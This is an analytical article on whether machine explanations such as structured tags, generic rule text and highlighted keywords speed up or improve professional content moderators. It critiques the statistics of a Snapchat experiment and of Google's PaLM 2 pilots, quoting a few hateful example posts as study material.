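# Do Explanations Help Content Moderators? Speed, Accuracy and the Cost of Wrong Explanations

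## How moderators review posts and what an explanation adds

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts may stay up on an online platform. Each platform has a written policy on what people may post, and enforces it with a mix of software and people. Professional moderators are trained in the policy and work for the platform or an outside contractor. They review one post at a time and decide whether it violates the policy. Software can display, next to the post, a reason for thinking that it breaks a rule. Researchers call this an explanation, and hope that it will save moderators time or help them avoid mistakes.

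An explanation can also be wrong, and a moderator in a hurry may accept it. Only two of the main experiments used professional moderators. The others used journalists, ordinary users or crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks and who usually have no training in any platform's policy. Moderators who know the policy by heart probably gain less from a reminder of it than these participants do.

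### From a report to a verdict

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) uses the post "immigrants are parasites" as an example to compare explanations. Software scans for posts like this one. If a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, is highly confident that the post violates the policy, the platform removes it immediately, before a moderator sees it. If the classifier is less sure, the post waits for a trained moderator. Moderators also review posts that users have reported and hear appeals.

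Meta sorts posts in more steps. Software settles some user reports, and the company ranks posts for human review by severity (how much harm could follow), virality (how fast people are sharing the post) and the likelihood of a violation. Before Meta ranked posts this way, its moderators spent most of their time on user reports and, according to the company, too much of it on posts that were trivial or clearly allowed. Each moderator works through a queue. Some posts need context that the text does not supply. For instance, whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between the two people. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, such posts go to teams with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them up to specialists. Moderators therefore see posts that looked serious, that were spreading or that the software could not settle, rather than a random sample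 of the platform.

Meta's moderators get at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*. Their screens also highlight slurs and dangerous organisations and show pop-up definitions of certain words. So when an experiment compares posts shown with an explanation to posts shown alone, participants reviewing the posts alone have less help than some moderators had by 2024.

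How moderators reach a decision after reading a post is less clear. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* and concluded that four things shape the judgement: recognising a pattern, subjective perception, shared knowledge, and ways of streamlining the work. If they are right, looking up a rule is only a small part of the job, and an explanation that repeats the rule may add little. As of 2022, Meta did not require its moderators to document a reason beyond classifying the post. The company could not tell the Oversight Board, the body it set up to hear appeals against its decisions, why two moderators had wrongly removed one post.

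Users can appeal when a platform removes their post and, in some cases, when it takes no action on a post they reported. In the European Union, where the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge such decisions, they have appealed 165 million of them through the platforms' own channels. Platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). These figures don't measure moderators' error rate, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong and software made many of those decisions.

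### Review time, precision and recall

Review time is the number of seconds a reviewer spends on one post before deciding. It averaged 18.14 seconds among the Snapchat moderators that Calabrese and colleagues studied. (This is different from the delay a user notices. TikTok reported a median of 3.05 hours to act on reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today.) At 18.14 seconds each, a million posts take about 5,040 hours to review, or 630 eight-hour shifts. Saving even one second per post, which a moderator may not notice, would save the platform about 278 hours, or roughly 35 shifts.

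The simplest measure of moderators' verdicts is accuracy, the share that are correct. But if 10% of posts violate the policy, a moderator who approves every post without reading it is still 90% accurate. Two other measures avoid this problem.

- Precision = violating posts judged violating ÷ all posts judged violating
- Recall = violating posts judged violating ÷ all violating posts

Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts, of which 100 violate the policy. The moderator removes 90 posts, and 72 of them are violations. Precision is 72/90, or 80%, and recall is 72/100, or 72%. The moderator has removed 18 harmless posts and left up 28 violating ones, yet accuracy is 95.4%. A stricter moderator would usually catch more violations but also remove more harmless posts. Explanations that only give reasons for removal could make moderators stricter in the same way, so an experiment that reports only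 accuracy can miss part of their effect.

Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This means about one in eleven of the posts that Meta acted against on Facebook did not violate the policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate because it measures mistakes as a share of all content. Of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content in one quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 0.1% by mistake. For example, if a platform carried 100 billion posts, removed 500 million and got 9% of the removals wrong, it would have removed 45 million posts by mistake, or 0.045% of all posts.

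To estimate precision, people label a sample of the posts again, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, as Meta's *Precision* describes. This checks one human verdict against another that was reached more carefully. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed violations are scattered among all the posts that stayed up.

### Forms of explanation

Explanations of the same post can differ greatly. The table's wording and shading are illustrative, except for the tags in the second row, which follow Calabrese and colleagues.

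| Form | What a moderator might see for "immigrants are parasites" |
|---|---|
| Generic | "Policy: no dehumanising comparisons of people based on a protected characteristic." |
| Structured | "immigrants" tagged as target and protected characteristic; "are parasites" tagged as dehumanising comparison |
| Word highlights | "parasites" in a dark shade, "immigrants" in a lighter one, "are" unshaded |
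| Counterfactual rewrite | "immigrants are neighbours", with the note that the model would not flag this version |
| Free text | "The post likens immigrants to parasites, which presents them as less than human because of where they come from." |

A generic explanation is the easiest to produce. The classifier picks a category and the system looks up the fixed text for it, so every post in the category gets the same explanation. A structured explanation requires a model that can find the relevant spans of text and identify the role of each under the policy. The extra detail seems to help, since structured explanations shortened review time for professional moderators at Snapchat.

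Word highlights usually come from a saliency method, which scores each word by its influence on the model's output. One simple version deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's estimated probability of a policy violation falls. If that probability is 0.95 for the full post, 0.15 without "parasites" and 0.60 without "immigrants", the two words score 0.80 and 0.35, and the software gives the higher-scoring word a darker shade. The highlights show which words influenced the model, which is only indirect evidence of what violates the policy. If a badly trained model flagged every mention of immigrants, "immigrants" would get the darkest shade, and a moderator could take that as a sign either that the model is faulty or that the word is offensive.

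A counterfactual rewrite changes the post as little as possible until the model's verdict flips. If the post is "immigrants are parasites", both "immigrants are neighbours" and "tapeworms are parasites" should flip the verdict. A moderator who sees both rewrites can tell that the model responds to the combination of a human target and a degrading comparison, which highlighting single words would not show. However, the moderator has more text to read.

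When research on abuse detection had hardly discussed explanations, Mishra and colleagues' *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) proposed that an explanation should establish the intent, pick out the abusive language and identify the target. The structured explanation of the sample post does all three. Highlights pick out words and leave the rest to the moderator, while a generic text covers neither the words nor the particular target. Free text can cover all three and can spell out an implied insult, which has no single word to tag. But Calabrese and colleagues point out that a language model's sentences are not guaranteed to contain any of the three elements.

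### Wrong verdicts, wrong reasons and over-reliance

Another post might read, "The minister called immigrants parasites and should resign." A model might tag "immigrants" as the target and "parasites" as a dehumanising comparison, and conclude that the post violates the policy. The tagged words are all in the post and the explanation matches the verdict, but the verdict is wrong because the model fails to recognise that the author is condemning the remark. A moderator who accepts the explanation would take down a harmless post.

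In the earlier example, "immigrants are parasites", the model might tag "are parasites" as a threat of violence when the post breaks a different rule. A moderator who follows the model still removes the right post, so anyone who scores only verdicts will miss the wrong reason. But the moderator may lose time looking for a threat that is not there, or may file the post in the wrong category. Meta trains its software on its reviewers' decisions, so a wrong category could turn up again in later flags.

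The accuracy of a model's verdicts differs from its explanation reliability, which is the share of explanations that give both the right verdict and the right reason. If 85 of 100 explanations give the right verdict, but 15 of those 85 give a wrong reason, the model's verdicts are 85% accurate and its explanation reliability is 70%.

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Agreement with a wrong model does not prove over-reliance, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone, so an experiment also has to measure how reviewers judge comparable posts without the advice. People can also ignore a tool after seeing it fail, even where it would have helped, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Calabrese and colleagues, citing 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, worried that trivial errors would cause this in their moderators, so they edited the simulated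 errors by hand to make them less obvious.

Moderators learn to distrust a tool that makes silly errors, but they are more likely to miss plausible ones. If models write more convincing explanations without becoming more reliable, moderators may ignore the explanations less often but also over-rely on them more.

### Human review in late 2026

Platforms are giving people fewer posts to judge. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to AI and rely less on outside contractors, once the new systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. Software would take over work such as the repetitive review of graphic content, while people would keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. In early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review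 teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Before deployment Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). According to a Financial Times report summarised in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models have already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta wants them to handle 90% of tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

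Meta employees dispute how well this works. They told the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had been a "mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up, while some human teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while results get worse in some languages. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, which a test of the systems' verdicts would not measure.

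*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% of them with automated detection. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in Europe in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today.

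The posts that still reach a person are likely to be those where the model was unsure or the stakes were high. Explanations will have to prove useful on these posts, but a model that is unsure of its verdict may well give less reliable reasons too. Research offers only partial guidance on how to divide the work between models and people. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) reviews studies of human and machine decisions in moderation and identifies 14 factors that influence whether a person's involvement is meaningful, but considers them not yet well enough understood. Platforms have not settled the matter either. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), the Oversight Board asked for public comments on when a system built on language models should pass a post to a human reviewer. It listed sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things such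 models still struggle with.

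## The Snapchat experiment with 25 professional moderators

At Snapchat, structured explanations shortened professional moderators' review time by 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while generic explanations made no measurable difference. Calabrese and colleagues had predicted both results. Even moderators who know the policy by heart have to find the words that break it, and the tags in structured explanations help them do that.

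Agostina Calabrese, the lead author, did this work as an intern at Snap, the company that owns Snapchat. None of the 25 moderators was a new hire, and all had experience with abusive language and text-only posts, although most usually review posts that combine text with images or video. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously measured how explanations affect professional moderators' speed.

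### One task on three screens

Each moderator judged whether 2,400 posts violated Snapchat's policy, 800 in each of three settings. In the post-only setting, moderators saw just the post. In the generic setting, they also saw the rule the post had supposedly broken, in wording adapted to the internal policy they knew. In the structured setting, highlights marking the relevant spans of the post replaced the rule, and a legend gave the role of each span, such as target or dehumanising comparison.

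The researchers randomised the order of the settings, so some moderators began with the tags and others with the rule or the bare post. They divided the posts into three blocks of 800 and rotated them across the settings. One moderator might judge block A without help, block B with the rule and block C with the tags, while another judged block A with the tags. If block A contained long or confusing posts, they would slow all three settings about equally. No moderator saw the same post twice, so nobody could save time by remembering one.

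The moderators' only training was one example of each screen. The researchers told them to judge the post, not the explanation, and warned them that the platform was recording their times. The posts appeared one per page in batches of 20, and the software logged when each post appeared and when the moderator moved on. At 18.14 seconds each, 2,400 posts take about 12 hours.

Moderators could have misunderstood the task and answered "no violation" whenever the tags looked wrong. In a pilot, one moderator judged the same 100 posts on all three screens and was 93% accurate each time. The researchers took this as a sign that the screens did not cause this confusion, but the evidence is weak because the moderator may have remembered the earlier verdicts.

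### The PLEAD posts

The posts came from PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata introduced in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022). Moderators work from detailed guidelines, but a classifier usually learns only from posts labelled abusive or not, so it may rely on cues such as the mention of a particular group. To address this, PLEAD breaks the policy into parts and tags the words in each post that correspond to each part.

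A post violates the policy only if it has all the parts of at least one rule. The rule on dehumanisation requires a target, a protected characteristic (such as ethnicity or religion) and a dehumanising comparison. "Immigrants are parasites" has all three. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison, but being an artist is not a protected characteristic, so the post is allowed. Another tag, negative stance, marks words with which the writer rejects a hateful statement. A post that quotes an insult to disagree with it gets this tag and counts as harmless, even if it has all the other parts.

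About a quarter of PLEAD's posts are not hateful. Of the whole dataset, 28% are derogatory, 25% dehumanise people, 17% contain threats and 5% support hate crimes.

The posts came from PLEAD, not from Snapchat. PLEAD takes them from a larger dataset presented in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), for which 20 trained annotators wrote posts meant to fool a hate speech classifier. After each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new posts and the annotators tried to fool it again. In the later rounds, half of the posts were copies of other posts with small edits that reversed the correct label, such as replacing "black people" with "the local council" or quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it. The dataset therefore has many borderline cases, which may resemble the posts that software passes to moderators in that both are hard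 to classify automatically. But 48% of the Snapchat moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review in topic, slang, jargon and abbreviations.

PLEAD's definition of hate speech is also narrower than a platform's policy. Platforms forbid threats and harassment even when the victim does not belong to a protected group, so a post labelled non-hateful in PLEAD can still violate Snapchat's rules. Calabrese and colleagues therefore reviewed the non-hateful posts that contained threats or insults and relabelled those aimed at people as violations.

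The experiment used gold explanations, which are tags produced by human annotators. The best published model for producing them had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 52.96%, and the researchers feared that so many wrong tags would hide the value of correct ones. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, later got about 74% on PLEAD with a newer model, though it only had to find threats, the easiest tags to recognise.

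### The simulated errors

The researchers altered a fifth of the explanations because moderators would soon have noticed if every one had been correct, and because no real tool is that accurate. Each setting had the following mix of posts.

| Posts per setting | Violates the policy? | Tags | Verdict of a moderator who simply follows the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 (80%) | Yes | Correct | Right |
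| 80 (10%) | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 80 (10%) | No | Misleading | Wrong |

The simulated model therefore had an explanation reliability of 80%, and 90% of its verdicts were right. According to the researchers, no model available in 2024 could match this.

One of the harmless posts reads, "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The writer is a woman answering an insult. In PLEAD, "Women" is tagged as both the target and the protected characteristic, "are scum" as a dehumanising comparison and "Shut up" as a negative stance. To simulate an error, the researchers deleted the tag for negative stance. The remaining tags satisfy the rule on dehumanisation, and a moderator who looks only at the highlights reads "Women … are scum". For other harmless posts, the researchers invented a tag for whichever part of the rule was missing.

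The researchers altered the tags on violating posts differently. In one post, the writer plans to see the world with a trans boyfriend but to avoid Muslim countries, which the post describes as full of terrorists. The correct tags mark "muslim" as the protected characteristic and "terrorists" as both the target and the dehumanising comparison. The altered tags mark "my trans boyfriend" as the target and protected characteristic, as if the writer were calling the boyfriend a terrorist. This is plainly a misreading, but the post violates the policy either way.

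A generic explanation of that post could be right even with the altered tags, because both versions contain a dehumanising comparison and so break the same rule. The generic setting may therefore have had fewer wrong explanations than the structured one, which makes it more striking that generic explanations saved no time.

### Measuring the time saved

Moderators work at very different speeds. With only the post on the screen, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. A saving of a second or so would disappear among differences of this size, so the analysis has to compare each moderator with their own usual pace. Calabrese and colleagues did this with a linear mixed-effects model, which in words and symbols is roughly:

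time = a + b × setting + c × length + m + e

Here "setting" is 1 if the screen shows an explanation and 0 if it shows only the post, and "length" is the length of the post. The term m differs for each moderator and is positive for slow moderators and negative for fast ones. The term e is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The researchers wanted to know b, the average change in seconds when an explanation appears, for the same moderator and a post of the same length.

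Statisticians write the same model as `time ~ setting + length + (1|moderator)`, where the last term gives each moderator a separate baseline. Winter (2013), in *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications*, explains the idea with voice pitch. Some people have higher voices than others, so ten recordings of one speaker are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how people talk. In the same way, 800 review times from one quick moderator are mostly evidence of that moderator's speed.

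To test whether b differs from zero, the researchers fitted the model with and without the setting and compared how well each version fit the recorded times. They did this separately for each kind of explanation. They first dropped the first 20 posts in every setting, to give moderators time to get used to the screen. They also dropped any post on which a moderator's time was more than three standard deviations from that moderator's average.

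With structured explanations, b was −1.34 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32, and the version that includes the setting fitted the data better (χ² = 17.808 with one degree of freedom, p < .001). Because χ² is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods, the recorded times are over 7,000 times as probable under that version as under the one without the setting. With generic explanations, b was 0.02 seconds, with the same standard error, and the two versions fitted the data almost equally well (χ² = 0.005, p = .94).

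Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or about 372 hours per million posts. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.0 seconds, or 200 to 550 hours per million posts. For generic explanations, the interval runs from a saving of about 0.6 seconds to a loss of about 0.6 seconds. Generic explanations are therefore very unlikely to save as much time as the structured ones did, but they could still save a fraction of a second per post.

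Hate speech accounted for 907,230 of the 22.1 million reports Snapchat users made in the second half of 2025, or about 4%, according to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026). If a moderator reviewed every hate speech report and saved 1.34 seconds on each, the company would save about 338 hours in six months, around a third of one full-time job. The same saving on all 22.1 million reports would be over 8,000 hours, but the experiment covered only hate speech in English text, and many of those reports concern nudity, spam or drugs, often in pictures.

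The model also assumes the saving is the same number of seconds for every moderator. A saving of 1.34 seconds would be a fifth of the fastest moderator's review time, which is hard to believe, but only 3% of the slowest moderator's. The true saving may well depend on how long a moderator usually takes.

It isn't clear which feature of the tags saved the time. The tags gave moderators different information from the generic explanation, and they also appeared on words that moderators had to read anyway, rather than in an extra paragraph next to the post. A fourth setting, with the same words highlighted but no legend, would have shown whether the roles matter or highlights are enough.

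### The effect of order

Calabrese and colleagues also compared each moderator's times with and without explanations, counting a change only if it was statistically significant (a z-score of at least 2 in either direction). With structured explanations, 9 of the 25 moderators became faster, 13 did not change and 3 became slower. With generic explanations, 5 became faster, 13 did not change and 7 became slower.

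All three moderators who slowed down with the tags had seen them in their first round. The paper's charts show a strong pattern when both results are broken down by the round in which moderators saw the explanation.

| Round with the explanation | Structured: slower / unchanged / faster | Generic: slower / unchanged / faster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 3 / 0 |
| Second | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 4 |
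| Third | 0 / 0 / 7 | 1 / 7 / 1 |

Practice probably explains much of this. Moderators who began with the tags did the post-only setting later, once they were used to the posts and the platform, so practice shortened their unaided times and made the tags look worse than they were. For moderators who saw the tags last, practice made the tags look better. Medical researchers call this a period effect when it occurs in trials that give each patient several treatments in turn. They deal with it by randomly assigning groups of patients to different sequences of treatments, as *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* describes.

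The Snapchat researchers also randomised the order of the settings, so practice distorts the average saving less than the table might suggest. By the charts' count, nine moderators saw the tags first and seven saw them last, while seven began with the post-only setting and nine ended with it. (The paper's text gives slightly different starting numbers, with eight moderators beginning with the bare post, eight with the rule and nine with the tags.) Practice therefore helped the post-only times slightly more often than the times with tags, so the true saving should, if anything, be slightly larger than the measured 1.34 seconds.

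The individual results do not establish that 36% of moderators benefit from tags and 12% are better off without them, because which group a moderator fell into depended heavily on the round in which they saw the tags. The correlation between that round and the change in their speed was .66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

In response to the worry about order, Calabrese and colleagues suggested in their paper that the PLEAD posts were unfamiliar and that moderators needed time to adjust in the first round, whatever the setting. But they argued that this could not fully account for the results, since those for generic explanations followed a different trend. They also pointed out that nine moderators started with the tags, more than with either of the other settings, and that two of the nine still became significantly faster.

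The last row of the table supports them. All seven moderators who saw the tags last became faster, compared with only one of the nine who saw the rule last. If practice alone were responsible, the second group should have sped up as well. But the middle row is evidence against them, since four of seven moderators became faster with the rule and none of nine with the tags. Generic explanations also showed an order effect, with a weaker but still statistically significant correlation of .41 (p = .04). With groups this small, some of the pattern is bound to be due to chance.

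The mixed-effects model has no term for the round, so it can't separate practice from the effect of the tags. It also uses one value of b for all moderators, so it allows some people to be slower than others but not to gain more from the tags. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a paper on eye movements that uses similar models, warns that leaving out such differences can make researchers find effects that do not exist. The model treats nearly 40,000 review times as evidence about the tags, but they came from only 25 people, and predicting how other moderators would respond depends on how much people vary.

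A cruder test gives a sense of how much this could matter. With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster and three became significantly slower. If each of these twelve had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, which is much weaker evidence than p < .001. The test ignores a lot of information, including the size of each change and the other 13 moderators, so it does not overturn the main result. The tags probably did save time on average, but the amount is more uncertain than a standard error of 0.32 seconds implies.

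The researchers released the moderators' anonymised judgements, so someone could check this without repeating the experiment. The improved model would be `time ~ setting + round + length + (1 + setting|moderator)`, which estimates the effect of practice and lets the effect of the tags vary between moderators.

### Accuracy

Moderators who work faster might also be more careless, so Calabrese and colleagues compared their accuracy with and without explanations. They found no significant change for either kind of explanation, including when they looked separately at the 80 harmless posts and the 80 violating posts with wrong explanations.

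Overall accuracy is not a good test here, because nine in ten posts violated the policy and every explanation, right or wrong, pointed towards a violation. A moderator who followed the explanations without reading the posts would have been 90% accurate. When moderators saw only the post, their accuracy ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%, so blindly following the explanations would have improved the score of any moderator who scored below 90%.

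The 80 violating posts with wrong tags don't help much in detecting over-reliance either. A moderator who believed that the writer in the earlier example was insulting the boyfriend would still give the right verdict. These posts can show whether an odd explanation puts moderators off a correct verdict, but over-reliance can show up only on the harmless posts, where following the tags leads to a mistake.

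Each setting had 80 harmless posts, so the 25 moderators gave 2,000 verdicts on them with the tags and 2,000 without. Suppose they wrongly judged 20% of these posts to be violations without help and 22% with misleading tags. The z-score for this difference would be about 1.6, below the researchers' threshold of 2, so they would have reported no significant change. Even that score is optimistic, because it treats every verdict as independent, although many came from the same person or concerned the same post. For a single moderator, the error rate would have to rise from 20% to about 34% to reach the threshold.

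In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) count treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference among the most common misinterpretations in science. There may be no difference that matters, or the study may have been too small or its data too variable to detect one. The paper recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers decide how large a difference would matter in practice and then test whether the data rule it out. In the Snapchat study, this would mean deciding, for example, to accept a rise in wrongful removals of at most one percentage point. Calabrese and colleagues did not run such a test, so their statement that moderators became faster "without any loss in accuracy" is too strong. They found no loss, and a large one is unlikely, but misleading tags could still have caused a few more mistakes.

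This matters more on a real platform, where harmless posts are far more common than they were in the experiment. Snap says it acted on 335,547 of the 907,230 hate speech reports that Snapchat's users sent in during the second half of 2025, or 37%. In the experiment, 90% of posts violated the policy. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since several people can report the same post. But moderators who expect most posts to be harmless may also be more suspicious of a tag than moderators who have just seen nine violations in a row. The experiment can't show whether this suspicion would make the tags less dangerous or just less useful.

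Accuracy was also hard to measure because the correct answers came from crowdsourced annotations, while platforms normally treat their moderators' own decisions as correct. When a professional moderator disagreed with a PLEAD label, the moderator may sometimes have been right. This need not bias the comparison between the three settings, which used the same labels, but it adds noise and makes a small effect of the tags even harder to find.

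The paper also doesn't give separate review times for posts with correct and wrong tags. The average saving of 1.34 seconds includes both, so moderators may have saved more than that on the 640 posts with correct tags and lost time on the other 160, for example by trying to work out why "my trans boyfriend" was highlighted. Or they might have been just as fast on the wrong ones, which would be worrying because it could mean that they weren't checking the tags. The difference matters for a tool that makes more mistakes than the simulated one.

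### What the moderators thought of the tags

In a short survey after the experiment, 21 of the 25 moderators (84%) said they preferred structured explanations, two preferred generic ones and two had no preference. Only nine moderators had become significantly faster with the tags, so at least 12 preferred them without a significant gain in speed. The tags may have made the work feel easier, which may matter in itself to people who read abuse all day, but the survey did not ask about effort or strain.

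Most of the moderators (60%) said they used the tags consistently, while 32% looked at them when in doubt and 8% ignored them. Only 8% said they used the generic explanations consistently, while 80% looked at them when in doubt and 12% ignored them. This fits the timing results, since a paragraph that most moderators read only when in doubt is unlikely to change how long they take. One of the three moderators who became slower with the tags said afterwards that they had ignored them, which is another reason to suspect that the order of the settings caused the slowdown, not the tags.

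The main complaints were that some tags were wrong and that moderators sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the highlighted words in context. So at least some moderators noticed wrong tags, even though the researchers had edited the errors by hand to make them less obvious. The survey does not show how many errors they missed. The moderators did not think better-designed tags could make them faster. They said the tags should serve as a guide and that they still had to read the post, which takes time however good the tags are.

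When the researchers asked what most often makes them unsure in their regular work, the moderators named slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and a lack of cultural context. Tags don't help much with these, because a moderator who doesn't know a word can't check a tag that marks it as a dehumanising comparison. Calabrese and colleagues suggested adding a free-text explanation for such posts, which they expected to make moderators more accurate but not faster.

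## Google's trial of highlighted keywords in a live review queue

Professional moderators at Google became more accurate, but not measurably faster, when software highlighted suspicious words. This is the opposite of the pattern at Snapchat. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models*, reported that recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11. Gains of this size would matter a great deal to a platform, but the trial's design makes it hard to attribute them to the highlights.

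### The queue and the keywords

The moderators, whom Google calls "human raters", worked through a live queue of English-language content that users had reported under more than 20 policies. About 10% of the reported posts were violations, compared with 90% of the posts in the Snapchat experiment.

The keywords came from PaLM 2, a language model that Google has since replaced with several generations of Gemini. To limit the cost, the researchers put all the policies into a single prompt. In an earlier test with four policies, combining them had made the model 2 to 14 points less accurate than giving each policy its own prompt. The researchers therefore shortened and broadened the rules. For example, a rule against dehumanising people because of their race might become a rule against talking about anyone's race. "My grandmother was the first Black woman on the city council" would break the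 shortened rule but not the original. They accepted such false alarms because a person would review the post anyway.

The model listed keywords to explain each verdict, and software highlighted them in the post. In one prompt from the earlier tests, a comment accusing Joe Biden of using Covid-19 to steal an election has the keywords "covid-19", "steal" and "election". Unlike Snapchat's tags, these keywords don't show what role each word plays under the policy. They also differ from a saliency method's highlights because the model writes the list itself, and nothing guarantees that those words determined its verdict.

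Moderators who chose to take part saw keywords for two weeks, on more than 500 posts. The researchers compared their verdicts with those the same moderators had given on more than 500 other posts in the previous two weeks, without keywords. Google's existing quality control system determined which verdicts were correct. Both gains were statistically significant (p < .001), while review time did not change significantly. Thomas and colleagues do not report how many moderators took part, how long they spent on each post or how accurate they were to begin with.

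### The gains per 1,000 reports

Without the starting values, we can only estimate the practical effect by assuming them. Suppose 10% of reports are justified, so 1,000 reports contain 100 violations, and precision and recall are both 70% without highlights. Moderators then find 70 violations, miss 30 and remove 30 harmless posts. With highlights, recall is 79% and precision 81%, so they find 79 violations, miss 21 and remove about 19 harmless posts. The table shows the same calculation for two other assumed starting values.

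| Assumed precision and recall without highlights | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 → 41 | 50 → 38 | 100 → 79 |
| 70% | 30 → 21 | 30 → 19 | 60 → 40 |
| 85% | 15 → 6 | 15 → 4 | 30 → 10 |

In every row, moderators catch nine more violations and remove 11 or 12 fewer harmless posts. These improvements eliminate a fifth of all mistakes in the first row and two thirds in the last, so it is hard to say how impressive the result is without knowing how accurate the moderators were to begin with.

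Because precision and recall rose together, the moderators can't simply have become stricter.

### Other possible causes

The pilot had no control group working without highlights in the same two weeks, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have raised the scores, such as a clearer policy, extra practice or a news event that brought in a lot of obvious hate speech. Moderators who volunteer to try a new feature may also read more carefully because they know someone will look at the results. The researchers compared the same volunteers across both periods, so a difference in skill between volunteers and other moderators can't explain the gains. But moderators who declined the feature might benefit less from it.

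The posts also differed between the two periods, and precision depends heavily on how many of them are violations. In the 70% example, moderators wrongly remove 30 of 900 harmless posts, or 3.3%. If their error rates stay the same but the share of violating posts rises from 10% to 17%, they correctly remove 119 posts out of 1,000 reports and wrongly remove 28, for a precision of 81%. The whole 11-point gain could therefore come from a change in the queue. A higher share of violations alone would leave recall at 70% in this example, but a higher share combined with more blatant violations could explain both gains. Thomas and colleagues do not report the share of violating posts in either period.

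The p-value for recall is puzzling too. If each period had 500 posts and 10% of them were violations, recall would be calculated from about 50 violations per period. A rise from 70% to 79% would then mean catching four or five more posts, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 30% of the time. Even a rise from 91% to 100% would not reach p < .001. So there were probably many more violations, either because "500+" means far more than 500 or because the quality control system checks violating posts more often. The analysis may also have treated several moderators' verdicts on the same post as independent.

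Google could have avoided most of these problems by showing the highlights on a randomly chosen half of the posts. Practice, news and policy changes would then have affected both halves equally.

The result for review time is uncertain for a different reason, the small number of reviews. The Snapchat researchers had about 20,000 review times per setting, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.32 seconds. With 500 per period and equally variable times, the standard error would be about 2 seconds, and only a saving of about 4 seconds or more would be statistically significant. Google's highlights may therefore have saved as much time as Snapchat's tags without producing a statistically significant difference.

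### The separate filtering pilot

A language model can save moderators much more time by filtering out harmless posts before they reach them. Thomas and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2 on the same kind of queue, in a separate pilot that did not test explanations. Over 30 days, they sent 2,700 posts to both the model and the moderators. The model ran in "shadow mode", so its verdicts did not affect the posts. The researchers estimated that the model could have removed 41.5% of the queue while sending moderators 95.1% of the violations.

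Out of 1,000 reports with 100 violations, the model would have set aside 415 reports, including about five violations, and passed on the other 585. The posts it set aside were probably quick to review, so moderators would save less than 41.5% of their time. The saving is still likely to be far more than the 7.4% that tags saved at Snapchat. Meta has since used a similar filter. WYSU (2025) reported that Meta said language models were screening out some posts that it was "highly confident" did not break its rules.

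By these figures, only about 95 of the 585 posts the model passed on would have been violations, a precision of 16%, and the rest would have been false alarms. This is acceptable for a filter, because a moderator reviews the posts it passes on. But if the keyword pilot used a similarly cautious setting, moderators saw highlights on many harmless posts.

### Wrong keywords

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assistance could bias moderators towards agreeing with the model. We can't tell from their pilot how often this happened, because they don't report how many highlighted keywords were wrong or how moderators judged the posts where they were.

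The rise in precision makes it unlikely that moderators simply copied the model, since they would then have removed far more harmless posts. They may still have followed it when its mistakes were plausible. The paper does not report whether the quality-control checkers saw the same highlights. If they did, and a misleading keyword persuaded both the moderator and the checker, the mistake would count as a correct verdict.

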